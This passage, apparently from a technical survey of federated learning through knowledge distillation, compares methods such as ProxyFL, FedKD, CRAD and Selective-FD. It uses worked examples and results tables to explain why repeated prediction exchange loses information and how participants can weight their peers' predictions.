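| Parameter averaging without a server | 77.6 | Yes |
| Parameter averaging with a server | 78.6 | Yes |
| ProxyFL | 80.8 | No |
| Pooled data | 90.5 | Yes |

ProxyFL's 7.4-point lead over training alone is an unfair comparison because the local-only models were trained with noise, as the last column shows. A hospital that trains alone shares nothing and has no reason to add noise, so its accuracy would probably be higher than 73.4%. Kalra and colleagues ran a noise-free comparison on MNIST, where ProxyFL still beat training alone, but they report none for the hospitals. The comparison with FML is fairer because the private models in both methods trained without noise, and ProxyFL beat FML by 3.4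 points.

The figures are also averages over the four hospitals' models, all tested on a combined set of images from the four hospitals. For each model, at least 70% of the test images came from other hospitals. The results therefore mainly measure how well a model handles images from other hospitals, and the gain on a hospital's own patients could have been much smaller.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *FedKD*, use the same division between a large private model and a small shared one, but with a server. Each participant trains both models on its own data, then compresses the small model's update and sends it to the server. The server averages the updates and returns the result. The two models also match some of their internal features, and each learns from the other's predictions with the loss

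$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{other}}\,\|\,p)}{L_{\text{large}} + L_{\text{small}}},$$

where the denominator adds the two models' label losses on the example. If the losses are 0.14 and 0.38, as for the hospitals' pneumonia image, this nearly doubles the distillation loss. If both are 1.5, it cuts the loss to a third. Models that are both wrong therefore influence each other little. However, the denominator includes the learner's own loss, so a struggling model also learns less from a good one.

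In the main tests, four participants fine-tuned a language model for two tasks, predicting which news articles people would click and finding tweets that mention harmful reactions to drugs. The scores below are out of 100, and traffic is per participant.

| Training | News score | Traffic | Drug-reaction score | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only baseline | 68.8 | – | 53.9 | – |
| Parameter averaging | 70.9 | 2.05 GB | 60.6 | 1.37 GB |
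| FedKD, four-layer shared model | 71.0 | 0.19 GB | 60.7 | 0.12 GB |
| FedKD, two-layer shared model | 70.5 | 0.11 GB | 59.8 | 0.07 GB |
| Pooled baseline | 71.0 | – | 60.8 | – |

FedKD nearly matched the pooled baseline with about a tenth of the traffic of parameter averaging, but Wu and colleagues had divided the data at random, so the participants' data were very similar. The journal version, *Communication-efficient federated learning via knowledge distillation* (2022), adds a harder test in which three participants have different collections of medical text with different labelling schemes. FedKD was again the best federated method in this test, leading by 3.9 points on one collection.

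Khalil and colleagues found a weakness in this approach when they compared DFML with a version of FML that has no server. The small shared models learned faster than DFML's models and were sometimes more accurate by the end of training. The private models were much less accurate than DFML's and also did worse than parameter averaging. A likely reason is that a private model trains only on its owner's inputs, while DFML's models also train on other participants' data. In FedKD's main tests, where every participant had similar data, the private models did slightly better than the shared one.

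### Sending one average prediction per class

Participants can also avoid sending models altogether. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, designed a method for phones and other devices that sends only one average soft prediction per class:

1. Each device trains on its private data and, for each class, averages its model's soft predictions on the examples with that label.
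2. After 250 training steps, it sends these averages to a server.
3. For each device, the server averages what the other devices sent and returns one soft prediction per class.
4. When the device next trains on an example of a class, it uses the returned prediction for that class as a second target alongside the label.

Suppose hospital A's network gives its pneumonia images average probabilities of 0.80 for pneumonia, 0.17 for fluid and 0.03 for healthy. Hospital B then uses those three numbers as the training target for every pneumonia image it has. B's network can learn that pneumonia generally resembles fluid, but not which images show the resemblance most strongly. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a 2 that looks like a 3 would have the same target as a 2 that looks like a 7. A hospital that has never treated tuberculosis can't use the average prediction for tuberculosis, because it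 has no images with that label. *Global prototype distillation for heterogeneous federated learning* (2024) averages each class's internal features instead of its predictions.

Jeong and colleagues gave each device 2,000 MNIST digits and then removed all but five examples of each of three classes. The table shows one randomly chosen device's accuracy, in per cent, and its total traffic.

| Method | 2 devices | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Traffic |
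|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 72.3 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 12.8 kB |
| Class averages and generated images | 84.6 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 6.0 MB |
| Parameter averaging | 80.8 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 154 MB |

Class averages used about 12,000 times less traffic than parameter averaging but were 8 to 20 points less accurate. Adding devices steadily improved parameter averaging but had no consistent effect on class averages, perhaps because ten numbers per class can hold only limited information.

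The generated images in the second row came from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Each device sent the server a few real examples of the classes it was short of. The server was to collect similar images, for instance through an image search, train the GAN and send the generator to the devices. The devices then used it to fill the gaps in their data. This roughly doubled accuracy over training alone. But the devices had to disclose some private images, and their choice of images could reveal which classes they lacked. Jeong and colleagues suggest hiding this by also sending examples of other classes.

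### Synthetic inputs in place of public data

Artificial images can also replace the public dataset. The participants or the server generate the images, everyone runs their models on them, and predictions are exchanged as in FedMD. Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, 13 used GANs. Three used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small steps. One used deep inversion, which repeatedly adjusts a noisy image until a trained network assigns it to a chosen class.

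Freire and colleagues reported that distillation beat parameter averaging by about 1–3% when class frequencies were mildly uneven and by 8–30% when they were very uneven. But generators are least reliable on very uneven data, where the same generator may train successfully or fail depending on its random starting values. Generators also require extra computation and can memorise private examples, so the artificial inputs they produce may not be safe to share.

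Freire and colleagues conclude that no kind of input is best in every setting. For small groups of institutions, they recommend starting with some public data and generating more where it falls short. But there is little evidence to guide the choice of generator. Only 26 of the studies measure the quality of their shared inputs, and only eight explicitly deal with inputs unlike the participants' data. None has released its full set of artificial inputs, so other researchers can't check whether a good result came from the distillation method or from an unusually good set of images.

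The procedures differ in what participants have to disclose and agree on. All of them also require a common list of classes.

| Procedure | What participants send | What they must share in advance | Which architectures may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFML | Whole models, to the aggregator and back | Nothing further | All |
| ProxyFL | Small proxy models, to peers | The proxy's architecture | Private models only |
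| FedKD | Compressed updates to a small model, to a server | The small model | Private models only |
| Class averages | One soft prediction per class | Nothing further | All |
| Synthetic inputs | Usually predictions on the generated inputs | The generated inputs or a generator | All |

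## Why repeated exchange can lose information

When hospital A runs hospital B's model on its own X-rays, it learns only what B's model predicts about those X-rays. If A then trains on the predictions and sends its own model to B, B learns only what A's model predicts about B's X-rays. Each transfer can lose information, and the losses can add up over many rounds. *Towards Model-Agnostic Federated Learning Using Knowledge Distillation* (Afonin and Karimireddy, 2021) works out how much information survives when two participants have different data, different models and no public dataset.

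### Alternating distillation

To get exact formulas, Afonin and Karimireddy replaced the neural networks with *kernel regression*. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the model's prediction for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example:

$$f(x) = k_x^\top (cI + K)^{-1} y.$$

Here $y$ lists the training labels, $K$ holds the similarities between every pair of training inputs, $k_x$ holds the similarities between $x$ and each training input, and $c$ sets the strength of regularisation. At $c=0$ the model fits its labels exactly, and a larger $c$ pulls its predictions towards zero. Different kernels represent participants with different architectures. This simplification is informative because very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) also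 relies on this connection.

Each participant wants its pooled baseline, the model it would get by fitting its own kernel to everyone's data. The simplest procedure that Afonin and Karimireddy analyse is *alternating distillation*:

1. Participant 1 fits a model to its private labels and sends it to participant 2.
2. Participant 2 runs that model on its own inputs and fits a model of its own to the predictions.
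3. Participant 2 sends the new model to participant 1, which runs it on its own inputs and fits a new model to those predictions.
4. The two repeat steps 2 and 3, with participant 1 sending its latest model each time.

After step 1, neither participant uses its labels again. Participant 2's labels never enter at all.

### An example with two inputs

This illustrative example is not from Afonin and Karimireddy. Each input is a pair of numbers, and a model multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results. Participant 1 has one input, $x_1 = (1, 0)$, and participant 2 has one, $x_2 = (0.5, 0.866)$. Both inputs have length 1 and label 1, and they point 60 degrees apart. Many pairs of weights would fit a single label, so each participant chooses the smallest pair that fits, which is always a multiple of its own input.

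If participant 1 trains alone, its weights are (1, 0), and it predicts 1 on its own input and 0.5 on participant 2's. Pooling the two inputs would give weights (1, 0.577), which predict 1 on both.

In alternating distillation, participant 2 receives the weights (1, 0), which predict 0.5 on its input. It fits that 0.5 with the weights (0.25, 0.433), which predict 1/4 on participant 1's input, where the label was 1. The prediction falls to 1/16 after a second round trip and 1/64 after a third.

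Each step is a geometric projection. Participant 1's weights always lie on the line through $x_1$, and participant 2's on the line through $x_2$. Each participant's new weights are the point on its own line closest to the weights it received. The two lines cross only at zero, so repeated projection shrinks the weights toward zero, faster the larger the angle between the lines. If the inputs were 30 degrees apart, 3/4 of the label would survive each round trip, and at 90 degrees none of it would.

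### The general result

With many inputs and any two kernels, participant 1's model after $t$ round trips is

$$g_t(x) = l_x^\top (cI+L_{11})^{-1}\Big[M_{12}(cI+M_{22})^{-1}L_{21}(cI+L_{11})^{-1}\Big]^t y_1.$$

The matrix $L$ contains similarities computed with participant 1's kernel, and $M$ contains those computed with participant 2's. The subscripts show whose inputs are being compared, and $l_x$ compares $x$ with participant 1's inputs. The bracket, read from right to left, describes one round trip. Participant 1 fits its current targets and predicts on participant 2's inputs, then participant 2 fits those predictions and predicts on participant 1's inputs.

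Afonin and Karimireddy prove that with any regularisation, the prediction for every input tends to zero as $t$ grows. To prove this, they rewrite the bracket as a pair of projections between two spaces that meet only at zero, as the two lines do in the example. If the participants' models differ, each round trip also includes contractions, which can shrink the result further. Predictions shrink faster when the regularisation is stronger, the kernels differ more, or the participants' inputs are less similar. In the two-input example, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared size of the weights reduces the returned label from 0.25 to 0.21.

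Without regularisation, repeated exchange can preserve some information. If the two participants have the same data and the same kernel, an exchange changes nothing, because each model already fits its targets exactly. If both participants in the example also have an input that depends only on a third weight, they can exchange its label indefinitely without loss, since both can fit it exactly. They lose the information that one participant's data determine and the other's do not, which is also the information they would most like to exchange.

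Afonin and Karimireddy describe an extreme case in which one participant has data from only the first two of four classes and the other has only the last two. They argue that each model's predictions on the other's data would be meaningless, so the models could not learn anything from each other. This conclusion is too strong for neural networks, because a participant that has never seen an 8 could still learn something about 8s from its peer's predictions on other digits. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student model learned about 3s in this way without seeing any, although its teacher had trained on every digit.

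Shrinking harms a classifier only when it is uneven, since halving the score of every class leaves the top class unchanged. Borup and Andersen show uneven shrinking in a single model that repeatedly trains on its own predictions. They split the predictions into independent patterns, each with a strength $d$ that depends on how much the training inputs vary in that direction. With regularisation $\lambda$, each round without labels multiplies a pattern by $d/(d+\lambda)$. If $\lambda=1$, a pattern of strength 9 keeps 90% of its size per round and one of strength 1 keeps 50%. After five rounds, they are at 59% and 3% of their original size. The model then classifies almost entirely by the strong pattern and makes mistakes wherever the right answer depends on the weak one.

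### Adding the true labels back

The obvious remedy is to keep using the labels. In *averaged distillation*, both participants train at the same time and exchange models after each round. Participant 1's next targets are the average of its true labels and the predictions of participant 2's latest model $g^2$ on its inputs:

$$\hat y_1 = \tfrac12\big(y_1 + g^2(X_1)\big).$$

Participant 2 does the same with the roles swapped. Deep mutual learning uses a similar target, but both of its networks train on the same images. Here, the peer may be providing targets for inputs unlike any it was trained on.

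In the two-input example, both participants start by predicting 1 on their own input and 0.5 on the other's. After the first exchange, each trains towards the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. The next target is 0.6875, and the sequence settles at 2/3. On the other participant's input, the final prediction is 1/3. The exchange no longer leads to zero, but each participant would have done better on both inputs by training alone:

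| Training | Own input | Other's input |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 1/2 |
| Alternating, participant 1 after one round trip | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Averaged, after many rounds | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ensembled, after many rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled | 1 | 1 |

Changing the balance between the true label and the peer's prediction doesn't help much. If the label has weight $\alpha$ and the peer's prediction has weight $1-\alpha$, the participant's prediction on its own input settles at $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is below 1 for every $\alpha$ below 1. The peer predicts too low a value because it has never seen the input, and any positive weight on its prediction passes that error to the participant.

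The labels have to be the original ones. Afonin and Karimireddy also analyse a version in which each participant averages its peer's predictions with its own previous targets. In the example, this multiplies the target by 3/4 at every exchange, so it still converges to zero, though more slowly than in alternating distillation.

Averaged distillation also gives the labels less weight as the group grows. With $M$ participants, each one averages its labels with the predictions of the $M-1$ others, so in a group of five the labels make up a fifth of the target. Zhang and colleagues' loss for larger groups avoids this.

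### Adding and subtracting models

Afonin and Karimireddy found a way to recover all the lost information in their setting. In *ensembled distillation*, the participants run alternating distillation twice, starting once from each participant, and keep every model. They then add the models from even-numbered steps and subtract those from odd-numbered steps:

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (-1)^t\big(g_t^1(x) + g_t^2(x)\big),$$

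where $g_t^1$ is the model after $t$ exchanges in the run that started from participant 1.

In the example, the two original models have the weights $x_1$ and $x_2$. On participant 1's input they predict 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. This is too high because the two inputs overlap and the sum counts some of the evidence twice. The models after one exchange predict 0.5 and 0.25, and subtracting both leaves 0.75. Adding the predictions of the next pair gives 1.125, subtracting those of the pair after that gives 0.9375, and continuing this way brings the total closer to 1. The total weights approach (1, 0.577), the same as with pooled data.

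The method depends on the same shrinkage that ruins alternating distillation. Without regularisation, if both participants had the same input, the two models' predictions for it would sum to 2 at every step, and the running total would alternate between 2 and 0 forever. A little regularisation prevents this by making these sums shrink over successive steps.

Afonin and Karimireddy prove that the full sum matches the pooled model on both participants' training inputs. If the two use different kernels, the sum may differ from either participant's pooled model on new inputs. The sum also takes a lot of computation. In a test with linear regression, matching the pooled baseline took 250 rounds and 500 models, all of which have to run for every prediction. They present ensembled distillation as a demonstration of their theory, not as a practical method.

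That linear test was a larger version of the two-input example. The models had 100 weights, and one participant had 90 examples while the other had 60, so neither could determine all the weights alone, but their 150 combined examples were enough. Alternating distillation performed worst and got worse with each round. Averaged distillation also performed worse than training alone.

### Tests with neural networks

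The neural-network tests used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, either both participants trained a convolutional network, or one trained a simpler fully connected network instead. To make the data differ, Afonin and Karimireddy gave one participant the digits 0 to 4 and the other the digits 5 to 9. They then pooled a chosen fraction of each participant's images and redistributed them at random. The participants had no digits in common at a fraction of 0 and similar data at a fraction of 1.

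In every setting, accuracy fell as alternating distillation ran for more rounds. It fell faster with regularisation, different architectures or different data, and different data had the largest effect. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST when one participant used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, which has no parameters to average with a network's. It also appeared with cross-entropy loss, although the theory covers only squared error.

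Averaged distillation generally stabilized within a few rounds, but its accuracy remained below the pooled baseline. Whether it beat training alone depended on the data. In one set of MNIST tests, the best result came from participant 1 in the first round, before it had learned anything from its peer. When the two participants had similar data, participant 1 had 70% of the images, so it had little to gain from a peer with fewer images of the same kind.

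When the participants had very different digits, both improved on their local models, and the improvement grew with the difference. Averaging only did harm in the two-input example, and the results probably differ because of how the researchers measured accuracy. They wanted each model to work on the combined data, and a network that has seen only the digits 0 to 4 can correctly classify at most about half of a test set with all ten. Even weak hints about the other five digits can raise that score. Classification also depends only on which class scores highest, so a model can give the correct class too low a score and still be right. These results don't show that either participant got better at the digits it already had.

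Averaged distillation also beat parameter averaging when the participants' data were very different. But when participants had different architectures and almost no digits in common, its accuracy swung widely from round to round. With five participants that had two digits each, all of them could benefit in the early rounds, but stopping early was better when their data overlapped very little. This may be partly because the true labels have a small weight in larger groups.

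Ensembled distillation improved with more rounds on MNIST when both participants used the same architecture, though it did not reach the pooled baseline in 20 rounds. It stopped improving on MNIST when the architectures differed, and in all the CIFAR-10 tests. Afonin and Karimireddy suspect that cross-entropy moved the CIFAR-10 networks too far from kernel regression. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST networks with different architectures also stopped improving, and they used squared error.

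### How public data change the result

The analysis assumes that participants have no public data, so knowledge can pass only through their private inputs. It also assumes that each model fits its new targets from scratch and keeps nothing from earlier rounds. FedMD differs on both points because its participants compare predictions on public inputs and then continue training on their private labels.

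These changes are enough to prevent the loss of information in the two-input example. Suppose the participants share two public inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both start with weights of zero. In each round, they adjust their weights just enough to fit their own label, average their predictions on the public inputs, and fit those averages. Both predict 0.75 on each private input after one round, 0.94 after two, and 0.98 after three. The error falls to a quarter of its previous value in each round, whereas in alternating distillation the label itself shrank by that factor. If (1, 0) were the only public input, the predictions would carry no information about the second weight, and the participants could not reach the pooled result.

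Passing on a model for further training also works here. Participant 2 could adjust the weights (1, 0) just enough to fit its own label, instead of fitting a new model to the predictions those weights give. If the two participants kept taking turns, the weights would approach (1, 0.577). DFML's aggregators do something similar with other participants' models.

Park, Hong and Hwang (2024), in *A Kernel Perspective on Distillation-based Collaborative Learning*, prove a much more general result for a kernel version of FedMD. If all participants use the same kernel and stop after a suitable number of rounds, each one's expected error is at most

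$$C\,B^{r}\,n^{-r/(2r+s)}\log n,$$

where $n$ is the total number of private examples. The constants $r$ and $s$ describe how well the kernel suits the task, and $B$ measures how poorly the public inputs cover the private ones. Apart from the slowly growing factor $\log n$, the error falls as fast as the best possible method could achieve with all the data in one place. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the number of participants, and their data may differ. The number of public inputs has to grow with $n$, though more slowly, and they must cover every region from which private inputs come.

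Requiring everyone to use the same kernel is a serious restriction, since a main reason for exchanging predictions is to allow different architectures. Models with different kernels can make different predictions on the public inputs even after training on the same data. For neural networks, Park and colleagues therefore add a step before participants exchange predictions as in FedMD. Each participant computes similarities between pairs of public inputs from its network's last hidden layer and sends them, and all the networks train to match the average of these similarities.

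The experiments tested this with 50 participants, four architectures and five regression tasks. The table shows the root mean squared error averaged over participants, so lower is better.

| Task | Alone | FedMD | FedMD with matched similarities | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Household energy use | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.085 |
| Rotation of a digit | 0.680 | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.139 |
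| Age from a face (UTKFace) | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| Age from a face (IMDB-WIKI) | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.095 |

Repeated exchange beat training alone on every task. On UTKFace, plain FedMD closed about 90% of the gap to the pooled baseline, but on energy use it closed only a fifth. Matching the similarities helped most on the synthetic function and on energy use, and made little difference for the two face datasets. The test data came from all participants' combined data, as in Afonin and Karimireddy's tests.

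Fang and colleagues show that labels also prevent collapse in gossip, where participants exchange predictions in pairs. However, differences between the participants' data can keep them from reaching the best joint solution.

### When repetition helps

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, found that training a single model on its own predictions for a few rounds, without new data, can reduce overfitting, while further rounds make the model too simple. The early rounds can help because the weak patterns that disappear first are often mostly noise. Afonin and Karimireddy extended this analysis to two participants.

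Borup and Andersen show that if the labels keep a fixed weight $\alpha$ in every round, the model approaches ordinary kernel regression with regularisation $\lambda/\alpha$ instead of collapsing. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal weights, the pattern of strength 9 settles at 82% of its full size and the pattern of strength 1 at 33%. Repeating the process forever is then equivalent to training once with twice the regularisation, which helps only if the original model had too little.

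*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) proved that in linear regression, several rounds of self-distillation can reduce the avoidable part of the error more than one round does, by a factor as large as the number of input features. On real regression datasets, repeated self-distillation reduced the test error by up to 47%.

The best weight on a teacher's predictions can be negative. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies a linear model trained on a mixture of the labels and its own earlier predictions. With the best mixture, the new model beats the old one at almost every level of regularisation. If the old model had too much regularisation, the best weight on its predictions is negative. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 where the truth is 1, and a copy trained on its predictions shrinks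 them again to 0.64. Subtracting 1.25 times the second prediction from 2.25 times the first gives 1. The minus signs in ensembled distillation work in a similar way.

Negative weights would help in the two-input example too. If each participant gave its label a weight of 1.5 and its peer's prediction a weight of −0.5, its predictions would settle at 1.2 on its own input and 0.6 on its peer's. The squared errors would total 0.20, compared with 0.25 for training alone and 0.56 for averaging.

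*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, studies a setting closer to a single step of alternating distillation. A student trains only on a teacher's predictions for new inputs, which may come from a different distribution than the teacher's training data. The student can do much worse than the teacher, as Afonin and Karimireddy's result suggests. But for linear regression, the best weighted combination of teacher and student beats the teacher at almost every pair of regularisation levels, even when the new inputs are unlike the teacher's training inputs. Unlabelled inputs can't determine the right weight, because they don't show whether the teacher or the student is closer to the truth. A small set of labelled examples is enough to estimate it, and participants with labelled private data could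 set some aside.

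## Deciding how much to trust each peer

Most of the methods described so far give every peer the same weight in the consensus target. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, equal weighting produced the wrong answer because eight of them had never treated tuberculosis. Even one such hospital can cause a wrong answer, because a network often makes confident predictions about images of a disease it has never seen.

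Suppose hospitals D, E and F run their networks on an X-ray showing tuberculosis, a disease F has never treated. The first three rows below show invented predictions, and the other rows combine them in different ways.

| | Tuberculosis | Pneumonia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital D | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Hospital E | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hospital F | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Equal weights | 0.437 | 0.507 | 0.057 |
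| Weights from confidence | 0.187 | 0.779 | 0.034 |
| Class-wise weights (CRAD) | 0.693 | 0.272 | 0.035 |

With equal weights, the target gives pneumonia the highest probability even though two of the three networks were right. F's network pulls the average toward pneumonia because it is much more confident than the other two.

Weak networks can also hold back a group, so Li and Wang slightly reduced the weights of two weak ones in FedMD's CIFAR experiments. One of these, a simple network, usually ended up among the best in the hardest experiment. Giving each network a single weight before the exchange begins is a crude solution.

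### Confidence

The simplest way to set weights separately for each input is to use the networks' own confidence. One version divides by the entropy $H$ of each prediction:

$$w_k(x) = \frac{1/H(p_k(x))}{\sum_l 1/H(p_l(x))}.$$

The entropies in the example are 0.75 for D, 0.90 for E and 0.15 for F. F therefore gets 73% of the weight, and the target assigns pneumonia a probability of 78%, so this rule makes the mistake worse.

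Experiments show the same weakness. *Selective knowledge sharing for privacy-preserving federated distillation without a good teacher* (Shao, Wu and Zhang, 2024) tested whether a network's confidence could separate its right predictions on public images from its wrong ones when each of ten participants had only a single class of image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, confidence did only slightly better than chance. A network trained only on 7s never sees another digit, so it doesn't learn to be less confident when shown one.

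*CRAD* (Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy-based weights with equal weights. The entropy-based weights raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 1.2 on PathMNIST, a dataset of colon tissue images.

### Agreement between peers

Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, base trust on agreement. Each participant $i$ compares its predictions on $n$ unlabelled public inputs with those of every peer $j$, and computes

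$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac1n\sum_x \frac{1}{H(p_i(x))}\cdot\frac{p_i(x)\cdot p_j(x)}{\|p_i(x)\|\,\|p_j(x)\|}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_l \gamma_{il}}.$$

The first fraction makes agreement count for more on inputs where participant $i$ is confident. The second is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions with no class in common. Each participant uses its weights to build its own target, trains on that target and its private labels, and then recalculates the weights.

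Fan and colleagues prove that the participants' predictions on the public inputs converge if every weight is positive, every network can fit its training data perfectly, and the same input has the same correct label distribution for every participant. As the predictions converge, the weights become equal. If only one participant has bad data and the others trust it least throughout, it has the least influence on the final predictions.

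Agreement doesn't show that a peer is right, though, and every participant agrees most with itself. If the weights came from the tuberculosis X-ray alone, D's target would give tuberculosis 56%, a clear improvement on equal weights, but F's would give it only 29%, and pneumonia 66%. F, the hospital that most needs correcting, would get a worse target than from a plain average, at least in the first round.

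### Accuracy on each class

Labelled private data are a better guide to a peer's reliability than its confidence. SPADE-KD's factor, for example, compares two models' overall losses on the labels. But a hospital's network may recognise pneumonia well and tuberculosis poorly, so CRAD (class-wise reliability-aware distillation) gives each peer a separate weight for every class.

Participants in CRAD send one another whole models and run them on their private inputs. Each also reports, for every class, how many training examples it has, how many examples it held out for testing, and what share of those its model classified correctly. For peer $j$ and class $c$, with $n$ held-out examples and accuracy $a$, the weight is

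$$\tilde a = \frac{a\,n+2}{n+4}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\tilde a(1-\tilde a)}{n+4}, \qquad w_j^c = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain the accuracy estimate is. Adding 2 and 4 stops a handful of examples from producing an extreme estimate. For each class, the receiving participant then combines the predictions in three steps:

1. It drops peers with too few training examples of the class. The cutoff was the median count on the CIFAR datasets and the 20th percentile on PathMNIST.
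2. It takes a weighted average of the remaining peers' probabilities for that class, and drops peers whose distance from this average is above the median.
3. It averages the rest with the same weights. After doing this for every class, it rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the example, suppose D's network classified 36 of 40 held-out tuberculosis images correctly and E's classified 16 of 20. Their weights for tuberculosis are 374 and 128, while F, with no such images, gets 16. The first step removes F and the second removes E, leaving only D's probability of 0.70. If all three hospitals have equally good records on pneumonia and healthy lungs, the second step also removes F's 0.97 for pneumonia, because it is furthest from the average. The final target gives tuberculosis 69%, compared with 44% under equal weights.

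One weakness of the formula is that it gives a peer more weight when its accuracy is more certain, even if that accuracy is low. With 20 held-out images, a network that gets all of them wrong has a weight of 314, the same as one that gets all of them right, while one that gets half right has a weight of 96. The filters therefore have to remove inaccurate peers.

The other weakness is that the reported accuracy measures how often a network recognises pneumonia, but not how often it mistakes something else for pneumonia. Suppose D and E each classified 18 of 20 held-out pneumonia images correctly, and F, a pneumonia specialist, classified 95 of 100 correctly. F's weight for pneumonia would be almost ten times D's or E's. The weighted average would be close to F's 0.97, so the filter would keep F, and the target would be 55% pneumonia and 43% tuberculosis.

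Bilbeisi and colleagues describe a case where the filter failed on a picture of a bird. The participant with the most bird images, 1,798, was also the most accurate on birds and gave "bird" a probability of 61%. Less informed peers had pulled the average down to 38%, so the filter removed the expert, and the final target gave "bird" only 24%. On a picture of a ship, the filter kept the expert, and the target gave "ship" 87%, compared with 59% under equal weights.

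CRAD beat equal weights by a small margin on CIFAR-10 and by nearly seven points on CIFAR-100, where each participant has few examples of any class. Six other weighting formulas with the same filters scored only 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than CRAD on CIFAR-100, so little of the gain depends on the exact formula. The improvement was mainly on classes that participants rarely saw. When tested on participants' own mix of classes, CRAD scored 1.3 points higher than equal weights on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 higher on PathMNIST, but 0.6 lower on CIFAR-10. All these results come from a single random seed.

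### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A participant can also judge whether an input resembles its own training data, and withhold its prediction if it doesn't. In Shao and colleagues' method, Selective-FD, each participant estimates the ratio

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\text{density of inputs like } x \text{ in participant } k\text{'s data}}{\text{density of such inputs among outliers}}.$$

A ratio near zero marks a public input as unfamiliar. The participant sets its cutoff using private examples it has held out. With a setting of 0.25, for instance, a quarter of those examples would fall below the cutoff. The server averages the predictions it receives and discards any input for which the average is still too uncertain. In the example, F would send no prediction, and the average of D's and E's predictions would give tuberculosis 65%.

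Both cutoffs need to be strict enough to keep out misleading predictions without leaving too few public inputs for the exchange.

Shao and colleagues also simulated four hospitals, each with chest X-rays from only one or two of three classes: normal, COVID-19 and other infections. Some existing methods did worse than having each hospital train alone. Selective-FD beat the best existing method by 4.0% when hospitals sent soft predictions and by 19.4% when they sent only their top answers. When a network is given an X-ray of an unfamiliar disease, its soft predictions may show some uncertainty, which a top answer leaves out.

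Kovalchuk and colleagues reduce the weight of unfamiliar inputs gradually. Each participant fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the logits its network produces on private examples. The fitted model gives a log-density $\ell_k(x)$ for the logits on each public input, which is low when they look unusual. The weights are

$$w_k(x) = \frac{\exp(s\,\ell_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(s\,\ell_j(x))}.$$

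At $s=0$ all the weights are equal, and a very large $s$ selects a single participant. The researchers found that $s=1$ often gave nearly all the weight to a few participants, especially early in training, when the networks had overfitted. Setting $s=0.25$ gave better results in most tests.

### When unequal weights help

Kovalchuk and colleagues' error bound for equal weights extends to any weights that add up to 1. The mean squared difference between the target and the ideal model's prediction is at most

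$$B_w^2 + \sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)\chi\big), \qquad \chi = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_k w_k(x)^2.$$

As before, $\sigma^2$ bounds the random error in each prediction, $\rho$ bounds the correlation between errors, and $B_w$ is the systematic error left after weighting. Equal weights give $\chi$ its lowest possible value, $1/M$ for $M$ participants, so they cancel random errors best. Dropping F from the group of three raises $\chi$ from 1/3 to 1/2. With $\rho=0.2$, this adds $0.13\,\sigma^2$ to the bound, so dropping F is worthwhile only if it removes more systematic error than that.

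Kovalchuk and colleagues' proof about training towards the target covers only one round with a fixed target, so it doesn't guarantee that each round improves on the last. The proof also assumes that the networks are of equal size, that the public inputs include every class, and that training on ideal public predictions would push a network in roughly the same direction as training on everyone's private data.

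The experimental results are consistent with the trade-off in the bound. Many of the experiments create uneven data by splitting each class among participants in shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose *concentration* controls how even the shares are. With ten participants, a concentration of 0.1 typically gives most of a class to one or two of them, while a concentration of 1 spreads it more widely. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on test images from all classes.

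| Rule | Dataset | Participants' data | Equal weights | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | CIFAR-100 | Concentration 1 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
| Agreement | CIFAR-100 | Concentration 1, two of ten with wrong labels | 28.5 | 30.6 |
| CRAD | CIFAR-10 | Concentration 0.3 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| CRAD | CIFAR-100 | Concentration 0.3 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| CRAD | PathMNIST | Concentration 0.3 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
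| Density of logits, $s=0.25$ | CIFAR-10 | Two classes each | 21.7 | 38.3 |
| Density of logits, $s=0.25$ | CIFAR-10 | Five classes each | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Density of logits, $s=0.25$ | CIFAR-10 | Nine classes each | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Selective-FD | CIFAR-10 | One class each | 15.8 | 81.0 |
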